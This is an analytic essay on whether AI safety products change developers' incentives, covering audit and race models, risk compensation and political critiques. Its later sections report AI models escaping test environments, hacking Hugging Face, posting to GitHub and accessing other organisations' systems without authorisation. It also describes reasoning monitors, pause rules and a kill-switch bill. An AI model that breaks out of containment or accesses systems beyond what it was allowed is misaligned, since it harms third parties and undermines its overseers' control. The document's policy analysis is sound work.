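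Harm falls to zero in the example only because Burnat and Davidson assume that the last unit of harm is as easy to remove as the first. The lower switching costs don't contribute to this result, since by their calculation an audit exposure of 0.42 would remove all the harm however hard it was to switch. They add that an auditor who depends on the developer contributes little to Δ, so a contract with an audit firm wouldn't necessarily have this effect.

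### What a cheaper tool changes

A better safety tool can be modeled as a reduction in k_e, the cost of mitigation in Burnat and Davidson's equations. If a tool halves k_e from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, with high switching costs and no audit, mitigation rises from 0.23 to 0.41 and expected harm falls from 0.37 to 0.19. Burnat and Davidson did not calculate this case themselves.

| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
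|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs, independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High switching costs, no audit, mitigation at half the cost (not in the paper) | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The tool cuts harm by about half without any change in the penalty, and it does more good than lowering switching costs. Mitigation depends on the penalty divided by the cost of mitigation, so halving that cost has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The developer would welcome the cheaper tool but presumably oppose the larger penalty.

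But if the penalty is zero, the developer does nothing, however cheap the tool is. A death could cost Larkline money, but nobody penalises it for lost sleep, so it has no reason to buy even a very good tool for protecting sleep.

The developer in the last row is still practising proxy compliance, because 0.41 is less than 0.6. Cutting the cost of mitigation could close the gap on its own, but the tool would have to cut it by about 70 per cent. A smaller cut combined with an audit would also work. If the tool halves the cost, an audit exposure of 0.12 is enough to remove all harm, compared with 0.42 at the original cost. So a tool that doesn't change the penalties can still make a later reform easier, because the reform can be weaker.

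The same equations suggest that the market will supply too few such tools. In the example, the tool prevents 0.18 units of harm but saves the developer only about 0.023 units in penalties and mitigation costs. The tool's maker therefore can't charge more than about an eighth of what preventing that harm is worth to society.

Expected harm in the model is per customer, so total harm also depends on how many customers use the system. If the tool made use grow to 1.97 times its old level, total harm would return to its original level. That might happen if phone companies had been keeping Larkline's chatbot away from children and stopped because of the filter. Growth that would have happened anyway shouldn't count against the tool, since the same growth without the tool would have brought nearly twice as much harm.

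Two of the model's assumptions make the tool look better than it may be. The model includes only one kind of harm, but Larkline's filter addresses self-harm and not lost sleep. The model also treats the developer's income from the sale as fixed, so preventing harm never reduces its revenue. Larkline's sadder goodbye, however, is profitable because it keeps people talking. A tool could make it cheaper to detect tired users, but Larkline would still lose ten cents for every hour they slept instead of talking.

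Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and their model leaves out rival developers, reputation over time and any private knowledge the developer has about the risk. They suggest testing the model where outside researchers gain new rights of access. If it is right, developers should then put more effort into reducing harm, and the gap between the performance they report and what outsiders measure should narrow. To test the effect of cheaper tools, one could check whether developers set a filter more strictly after its price suddenly falls or just keep the savings.

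### Racing for a prize

Larkline also has competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster ones, for example by delaying a release for more testing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety, which encourages the others to skimp too. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another.

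*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that when skill matters more, a team gives up less of its competitive position to reach a given level of safety. A tool that let teams be safe while losing less performance should therefore make the race less dangerous. But safety can hold a team back in more than one way, and a tool may help with only some of them.

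*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses a game that models the cost of safety separately from the time it takes. Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development costs 1 in the paper's example and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves faster, say at speed 1.5. In each round, the companies share a market income of 4 in proportion to their speeds. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 after paying for safety. If both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The company that finishes first also wins a large prize, but a company that ignored safety may lose everything in a disaster.

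A company earns 1.4 more per round by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. A free tool that did all the safety work would reduce c to zero and cut this advantage to 0.4. The Unsafe company would still be 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one.

How much the tool helps depends on what the companies are competing for. Cimpeanu and colleagues distinguish a short race, in which the prize is worth far more than the income along the way, from a long race, in which the prize is too distant to matter. Companies in the model tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. In the short race, safe development prevails only if the probability of disaster from unsafe development is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent when s is 1.5. The formula doesn't contain c, so the free tool makes no difference. Even a tool that cut the speed advantage to 1 per cent would lower the threshold only to 67 per cent,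 because the slightly faster company would still take the whole prize.

In the long race, if nobody catches the unsafe companies, the threshold is:

[4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] ÷ [b(1 + 3s)]

where b is the market income of 4. This comes to 64 per cent when safety costs 1 and 18 per cent when it is free. The tool that made no difference in the short race now makes safe development prevail at much lower levels of risk.

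Larkline depends on monthly fees, so its position looks more like the long race. A developer that expects the first company with human-level AI to dominate the market for decades is closer to the short race, and a cheaper filter will not slow it down. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that every company competes with every other. They may be too pessimistic, because unsafe development was much less common when Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated networks in which a few companies had far more rivals than the rest.

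### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants raced in pairs, each playing a company, with the payoffs and speeds described above. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

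The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

People chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but people did not. The researchers had also predicted that attitudes to risk, measured by people's choice of gamble in a separate task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear sign of this. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically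 significant in regressions controlling for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, may explain why a 90 per cent risk deterred people so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and your rival always chooses Safe. If you do the same, you earn 59 points, which is half the prize plus one point per round. If you choose Unsafe just once, you win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, because you took the risk in one round of nine. Your expected earnings are then 99 points. Now suppose a free tool removes the cost of safety. Always choosing Safe earns 68 points, and choosing Unsafe once earns 107. The tool reduces the gain from choosing Unsafe once by only one point, from 40 to 39.

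The finding in the paper's title came from a search for other patterns after the planned comparisons had failed. The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a person would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. In the type of regression the researchers had planned, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

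The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the regression controlled for each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

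The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because everyone in it had a rival. It didn't include a safety tool either. A follow-up could make Safe free for one group, make Safe and Unsafe equally fast for another, and have a third play alone. If the arithmetic above is right, making Safe free should change behaviour much less than making the speeds equal.

The game also omits the people AI might harm. A setback harms only the winner, and a player who finishes second faces no risk no matter how many corners they cut. Real developers might behave better than these players because they fear prison or care about strangers, or they might behave worse because most of the damage would fall on someone else.

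In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game with up to five players. Adding competitors did not consistently lead to more unsafe play, although Armstrong and colleagues' model might suggest that it would. This is only weak evidence against that model, because AI players that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race.

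### Taking more risk because it seems safer

People may respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a 2000 review by Hedlund found risk compensation in some settings and not in others. The effect depended on whether people noticed the safety measure, how much they thought it helped, whether they had a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they had.

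All of these conditions seem likely to hold for an AI developer. It knows which safety tools it has installed and has probably seen test results that make them look good. It earns more when its system is more capable or more widely used, and it decides when to release the system.

The essay *Notes on risk compensation* models a developer with no rivals. Others do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe.

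The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is less than k. Each extra unit of safety work therefore leads it to deploy one more unit of capability. If k is 1, raising safety work from 2 to 4 raises capability from 1 to 3, and the probability of a catastrophe rises from 39 to 53 per cent.

Flying followed a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But later improvements made each flight much safer, partly because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The model gives the same result if extra capability stops being useful at some level, say 3. When safety work rises again, from 4 to 8, capability stays at 3 and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe rises to 69 per cent.

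So it matters a great deal how much safety concerns are slowing developers down. A developer already moving as fast as it can cannot respond to a safety tool by speeding up. The essay's author thought that developers were not holding back much at the time but might do so later, when AI's benefits and dangers are greater. One reader replied that developers may never hold back much, in which case safety work is simply good. The same reader argued that much safety research also reveals how dangerous AI systems are, which should make developers more careful, unlike a tool that only makes the systems safer.

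*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models competition among several developers. Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* that a breakthrough in safety can leave AI as risky as before, because each company uses it to push for more performance than its rivals. The exception is when companies have already reached the highest performance they can achieve. A small safety improvement may therefore do the most good among companies that care least about safety.

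*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power has similarly mixed effects, because developers can use it for safety or for performance. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

The essay suggests that better safety technology typically makes things worse overall when life without AI is better than a catastrophe and developers are holding back a lot. Modeling Cooperation, which made the web app, thinks this outcome is highly unlikely in practice, partly because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance. The essay's formula assumes something similar, since doubling the safety work makes twice as much capability equally safe. A self-harm filter for today's chatbots does not meet that condition. It may persuade Larkline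 to sell to more people, but it gives the company little reason to build a far more powerful AI.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety improvement competition would cancel out. In its model, three developers race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from getting there early, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them would destroy the value of all three. At first they use half of their computing power to make AI more capable and 5 per cent for safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

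If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and developers kept racing at the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. But because the race would be safer, developers would raise the share they spend on capability from 50 to 61 per cent, and the probability would fall only to 66 per cent. With this improvement and larger ones, the faster race cancels out between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit, so better safety research still does considerably more good than harm.

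In Gan's model, using more computing power for safety also lowers the risk, but by less than coordination would. If all three developers had to use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. If a common rule also set their speed at the level best for them jointly, the probability would fall to 4 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

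These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to use half their computing power for capability. The model also fixes how much they devote to safety, but a real developer might cut its own safety team when it buys a good tool from someone else, which would cancel out more of the benefit.

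To measure risk compensation, a researcher would need to know how often an AI system causes harm and how widely people use it, at companies with and without the tool. The study would also need to run for long enough, because developers take a while to respond. Injuries should fall in the month after Larkline buys its filter. But if Larkline opens the chatbot to fourteen-year-olds a year later because the filter makes that seem safe, a study that ended after the first month would miss that change.

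## Arguments that safety products protect existing incentives

The models above hold the law fixed and describe how a safety tool changes a company's behavior. Critics of safety products worry that they help keep the law as it is, or that they save developers money without making anyone safer. Four arguments support these worries: legitimation, substitution, relief of pressure and profit. They rest on different premises, and substitution and relief of pressure can't both fully apply to the same product.

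### Turning disputes into administration

Testing cannot settle some disputes about AI. Warehouse workers may object to software that tracks their every movement, and the software's accuracy doesn't answer their objection. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, argues that the language of safety turns such disputes into administrative matters. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote the piece two weeks after the White House issued an executive order on "safe" AI.

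The **legitimation** argument rests on the premises that AI is profitable partly because of arrangements people could challenge, such as constant surveillance and workers' weak bargaining power, and that politicians look for goals that rival camps can share. Safety is such a goal because it appeals both to people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity and to people who fear that it will unfairly reject their job application. Officials pursue safety through standards, reports and audits, and a system that passes its audit comes to seem acceptable. Campaigners who have accepted safety as the goal can complain that a company did its audit badly, but they find it harder to object to the surveillance.

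Chen's evidence is a parallel from the history of American policing. In *The First Civil Right*, the political scientist Naomi Murakawa describes how the Truman administration responded to white mobs' attacks on Black Americans by promising a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers modernised police forces instead of reducing violence, and according to Chen, their work helped to fill America's prisons.

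Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, explains why some harms escape this kind of administration. People tend to call a system safe if nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose hiring software rejects a woman for a reason closely correlated with her sex. She has to prove that this happened, and she can't if the software gives no reasons. An employer that explained every decision would give her evidence, so it can look safe more easily by keeping its reasons secret. Deepak P. fears that racist policing software and systems that set poor wages for gig workers could acquire a "veneer" of safety in this way.

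Larkline could benefit too. Suppose a legislature defines a safe chatbot as one that responds correctly in 95 per cent of conversations about self-harm. Larkline could meet that standard and cite its compliance whenever someone asked about payment by the hour.

The best reply is that the argument assumes, with little evidence, that people would have fought the larger dispute, and won some of it, if nobody had offered them safety. Murakawa's history can't establish this by itself, because a government that did nothing about the mobs might not have been any more willing to restrain its police. Deepak P. offers a more recent but also weak sign of influence. The European Union's 2021 draft of its AI law mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, while a December 2023 European Parliament press release referred to making AI safe. But the same sentence also promised respect for fundamental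 rights, and a press release is a poor guide to what a law requires.

Politicians have also used fears about safety to demand much more than paperwork. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Chen could answer that even this bill addresses machines escaping control, not surveillance or wages.

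Chen accepts that AI should be safe and that many people are making it safer, but objects to everyone campaigning in the name of safety. This objection gives developers little reason not to build a self-harm filter, though they should be careful about what they claim for it.

### Supplying what companies would have bought

The **substitution** argument assumes that a developer spends on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. It also assumes that outsiders, such as charities and universities, often do the kind of safety work the developer would otherwise have paid for. If both are true, the developer can cut its own spending by the amount the outsiders supply.

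Suppose Larkline finds it worthwhile to buy $20,000 of filtering a month and no more. If a charity supplies $5,000 of filtering a month for free, Larkline cuts its own spending to $15,000, and its users are as safe as before. In effect, the charity has given Larkline $5,000. If the charity supplied $30,000 of filtering, Larkline would spend nothing, and users would get only $10,000 of extra protection for the charity's $30,000.

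People who accept this argument still recommend outside safety work that no developer has a commercial reason to buy, such as research on how countries could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty.

The reply is that the effect depends on what the outsiders supply. The charity in the example gives Larkline a fixed amount of filtering. Research more often makes each further improvement cheaper, which gives a developer a reason to buy more. The developer in Burnat and Davidson's model responds to a cheaper tool this way. Published research can also help every developer, whereas Larkline would count only its own savings when deciding whether to pay for it. Outsiders who care about a harm for its own sake may also work on the parts of it that newspapers don't report.

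Companies plausibly spend more on safety when they have more to lose, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026, described below, fits this. How much a developer cuts its own safety budget when outsiders help is conjecture. Finding out would require seeing that budget before and after a comparable free tool appeared.

### Preventing the failures that lead to laws

A warning sign is a visible failure that makes companies, governments or the public take a risk more seriously. According to the **pressure-relief** argument, safety products can do harm by preventing warning signs. It has four premises:

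- Governments regulate AI mostly in response to visible failures.
- Safety products prevent small, visible failures more reliably than large or hidden ones.
- With fewer visible failures, governments pass fewer or weaker laws.
- The missing laws would have prevented more harm than the products do.

A more elaborate version describes a cycle. After a failure, customers and officials demand more safety, companies spend more on it, and failures become rarer. People then lose interest and companies relax until something else goes wrong. In the long run, the number of failures depends on how many the public will tolerate. An outside product that prevents a few failures only makes people lose interest sooner.

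This argument conflicts with the argument about substitution. If Larkline drops its own filter whenever a charity supplies one, its users suffer as many failures as before, and the pressure on legislators doesn't change. A product can relieve that pressure only to the extent that it adds to the protection the company would have provided anyway.

The most important reply is that the failures would hurt people. Suppose the vendor of Larkline's filter withheld it in the hope that injuries would lead to a liability law. On the earlier figures, this would cause far more injuries over ten years than the law could prevent, and the people injured would not have consented to being used as evidence for it. Supporters of the argument can answer that they don't want to withhold anything, and only advise donors to spend additional money on something else. This conclusion is much milder, and the argument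 supports it better.

Some products both prevent harm and produce warnings. If Larkline's filter sent a regulator a record of every dangerous reply it blocked, the regulator could learn about the problem before anybody died. The argument therefore applies more strongly to products that keep near misses secret.

The argument also holds only for a limited time for those who fear that AI systems might one day take control from humans, because a failure can teach legislators something only if they are still able to legislate afterwards. Nobody knows when AI systems will be capable enough to take over, but on this view, measures that contain them become more valuable once they are, even if those measures prevent warning signs.

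### What followed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI models when the models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The models obtained some private data in the breach, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. If the pressure-relief argument ever applies, it should apply here, because this warning drew so much attention and did so little damage.

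A safety product might well have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day beforehand. The estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. Still, the company already had monitors of this kind, but it lacked a strong enough reason to use them everywhere and did not run them on these tests.

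OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and changed how it trains and tests models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards. The company put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing where software tools are used by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the breach. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. After a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

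These measures were expensive, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In early August it had also concluded that another model, the then-unreleased Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, at which its own policy required a pause. Safety researchers were also leaving, which gave the company a third reason to act. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more would have left without a pause.

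Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, but said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It had once promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February, five months before the breach. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman thought the length of any slowdown would depend partly on market pressure, as the models of AI races would also suggest.

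#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in an emergency.

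The draft bill is dated July 13, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out was three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the intrusion. The breach can't have inspired the bill, so the timing supports the pressure-relief argument less strongly than it first appears. The breach did give the sponsors an example, and they had another from June, when the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Lieu complained in *AI already too powerful* that the government had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

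According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover AI systems whose training used computing power costing more than $100 million. A company offering such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The government could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, and ten times as much if it ignored an emergency order.

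The bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Reportable incidents include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a loss of control over an AI system, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in such a test. The bill also covers only systems offered to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking.

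In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help the bill if he has to reintroduce it in January.

#### Other responses in Washington

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for answers by October 1, and complained that the company had removed important details from its published account (Solender and Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had examined the models' behaviour, but their review was limited in scope. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

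Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that another Democrat, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to use the incident to strengthen the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the most advanced AI. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but she had not published new wording by late that month. Congress could thus respond to the incident with a law that requires less of developers than the states would have.

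Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, so the industry was governed by state laws and general statutes. It isn't clear that the general statutes cover the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI system. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the main US law against hacking when an AI system breaks in without instructions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, thinks that the law would probably prohibit the same acts by a human. But nobody at OpenAI directed the intrusion, and the firm also sees a possible gap in Britain's hacking law, which dates from 1990.

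### Safeguards changed more than incentives

By late November, OpenAI had changed its safeguards considerably, but Congress had not changed the company's legal obligations. OpenAI still decides whether to pause a training run, and a new chief executive could abolish the 30-minute rule. California already required developers to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. OpenAI probably spent more than that on computing power just to investigate the breach; experts told Forlini the computing power cost between $4 million and $15 million. European regulators already had stronger powers.

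OpenAI's incentives did change in a looser sense. The company would presumably lose more staff and customers after a second breach, and it would face senators who already suspect it of recklessness. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, nobody has raised the legal penalty, but the company may now expect a larger one. This effect could fade if nothing goes wrong for a year or two.

The Kill Switch Act would make a more lasting change. It would move the decision to shut a system down from a company that profits from it to a government department, and that power would remain after a change of management. This change is transformative by the four-question test, although the bill wouldn't make developers pay for the harm itself. Fines of $2 million a day come to $730 million a year. That is more than the smallest covered company might earn from its system, but it would threaten the largest much less.

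The record supports some of the pressure-relief argument. A visible failure got the attention of legislators in both parties, and a company responded with safeguards it could have adopted earlier. It is less certain that such attention leads to law. ABC News reports that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed in Congress over the years, and that a bipartisan group's 2024 proposal to spend at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards led to little. The breach has not yet led to a federal law, so the public would have lost none if OpenAI had run its monitors and prevented the breach. But four months is a short time for Congress, and the breach may still help a bill pass in 2027. The claim that such a law would prevent more harm than the monitors is conjecture.

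One case suggests that near misses may not prompt reform the way real failures do. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, it described another model, which it had paused after the model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act announced it, they mentioned the breach but not the GitHub episode, perhaps because that episode had no obvious victim.

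### Selling more because it is safer

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also quotes Mark Beall, the head of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill and argues that brakes are "the reason cars go fast". He expects the bill to be good for business because developers who can monitor and shut down their systems will release them faster, sell them for riskier uses and win customers from rivals.

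Beall meant this as a recommendation, but critics can use the same prediction for their **profit** argument. They agree that customers avoid AI they can't trust and will buy more if monitors make it reliable. They add that wider use brings harms the monitors don't catch, and that richer developers are harder to regulate. Unlike risk compensation, this argument doesn't require anyone to become less careful. Larkline could run its filter exactly as before and still cause more harm because it has more users.

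Suppose the filter cuts serious injuries from 100 a year to 30, and reassured phone companies then bring in 50 per cent more users. Injuries rise to 45, still less than half the original number. But the filter doesn't reduce lost sleep, which rises by 50 per cent. Larkline's income rises from $4 million a month to $6 million. The extra $2 million is 100 times the price of the filter, and Larkline could spend some of it lobbying against any law that threatened payment by the hour.

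One reply is that profit also leads companies to install the filter without a law requiring it, which is central to the business case for safety companies. Another is that the new users presumably benefit from the chatbot, so more use is not purely harmful. The critic has to show that the added harm outweighs these benefits and the prevented injuries combined. For Larkline, that depends on how one weighs a great deal of lost sleep against 55 serious injuries.

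The evidence for the shared premises is thin. Beall offers a prediction but no sales figures. OpenAI's practice before the breach suggests that it took more care over what it sold, because it did not apply all of its public products' safeguards to its internal tests. When it later repeated the hacking test, it found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. One would expect a company that uses safety to sell its products to protect customers first. But OpenAI also left safeguards off because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack without them.

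The claim that safer products make developers politically stronger is plausible for Larkline only because of how the example is set up. A researcher could test the claim by checking whether developers lobby more against regulation after a safety product increases their sales, and comparing them with developers whose sales grew for other reasons.

### Safetywashing

None of the four arguments requires anyone to be dishonest, but safetywashing requires dishonesty or at least carelessness about the truth. It means presenting a product, policy or piece of research as making AI safer when one knows, or should know, that it does much less than claimed. Audit washing is a variety of safetywashing that relies on an inadequate audit.

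Larkline is safetywashing if it advertises its chatbot as "safe for your wellbeing" because it has a self-harm filter, while its own records show users losing sleep. The filter vendor's engineers may have told everyone exactly what the filter can and cannot do. But a legislator who hears about the filter may still decide that chatbots are under control and drop a liability bill, in which case the engineers' sincere work has the same political effect as Larkline's advertisement.

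The difference affects the remedy. A consumer protection agency can compare Larkline's claims with its records and punish it for a misleading advertisement, but it can't sensibly punish engineers for building a filter that works. In that case, the remedy is for campaigners and legislators to keep asking about the harms the filter doesn't address.

It also means that a product's effect on politics is poor evidence of anyone's motives. Deepak P. reads technology executives' enthusiasm for AI safety as a sign that it doesn't threaten their dominance, but fear could explain their enthusiasm equally well. What a company gives up is a somewhat better guide to its motives, because empty gestures usually require little sacrifice. OpenAI's delayed training and its 20 per cent monitoring bill are hard to explain as mere publicity. They are good evidence that the company took the problem seriously,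 but they don't show that the monitors will catch the next model that gets out.

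## Arguments that safety products can change incentives

OpenAI had monitors before the Hugging Face breach, but it lacked a strong enough reason to run them on its internal tests. Some founders of safety companies hope their products will help create such reasons. A product might do so through buyers, insurers, legislators or the political weight of the safety industry.

### The case for safety companies

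Apollo Research tests AI models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, looking mainly for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It said that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It also planned to sell "AGI safety products", starting with tools for monitoring coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has argued for such products at greater length.

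The case for AI safety products holds only if what customers will pay for is close enough to what reduces extreme risks, such as humans losing control of AI. Supporters accept that where the two are far apart, a safety company is a bad idea, because its customers will pull it away from reducing those risks.

Supporters of safety products think that safety work can sometimes transfer from one setting to another. If AGI turns out to be a scaled-up version of present systems, a monitor that catches today's agents cheating on a task could develop into one that catches AGI doing something worse. Work can also transfer between problems. A bank that wants to stop an agent from leaking its data and a developer that wants to stop a model from scheming both need a way to notice when an AI system does something it shouldn't. Supporters acknowledge that people who think safe AGI requires a theoretical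 breakthrough have reason to reject this argument.

Supporters also argue that investors could help fund safety research on a larger scale. AI systems can do a growing share of this research, and running them takes a lot of computing power. At the start of 2026, supporters expected that an organisation could soon spend $10 million to $100 million on such research, and thought investors would provide money faster than charities. But investors expect a return, so raising money from them makes the condition about customers matter more.

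They thought monitoring was the most obvious product to sell because many kinds of business would want it, though they admitted that nobody had yet verified this in practice. Apollo has since built a monitor called Watcher, which, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, lets a company enforce rules on its coding agents and see what each agent is doing. Sales of Watcher would show that companies want to supervise their agents. To confirm the rest of the argument, Apollo would have to show that what it learns from these agents helps it catch scheming in more capable models. Its customers' code is confidential, so the most useful examples could be hard to share with other researchers.

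BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes a broader case for startups while granting that "Markets are terrible at pricing safety." It argues that a company quickly learns from its revenue whether anyone wants its product, whereas a research group can spend years persuading funders that the wrong problem is important. It also compares AI to card payments, where shops, payment processors and banks can each stop a fraud. A dangerous request to an AI system likewise passes through several companies' software, and startups could sell a safeguard at each point. BlueDot has an interest in this argument because it helps people found such startups, and one of the essay's two authors is building one.

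But revenue only shows what buyers want, so the vendor of Larkline's filter would learn nothing from its sales about lost sleep.

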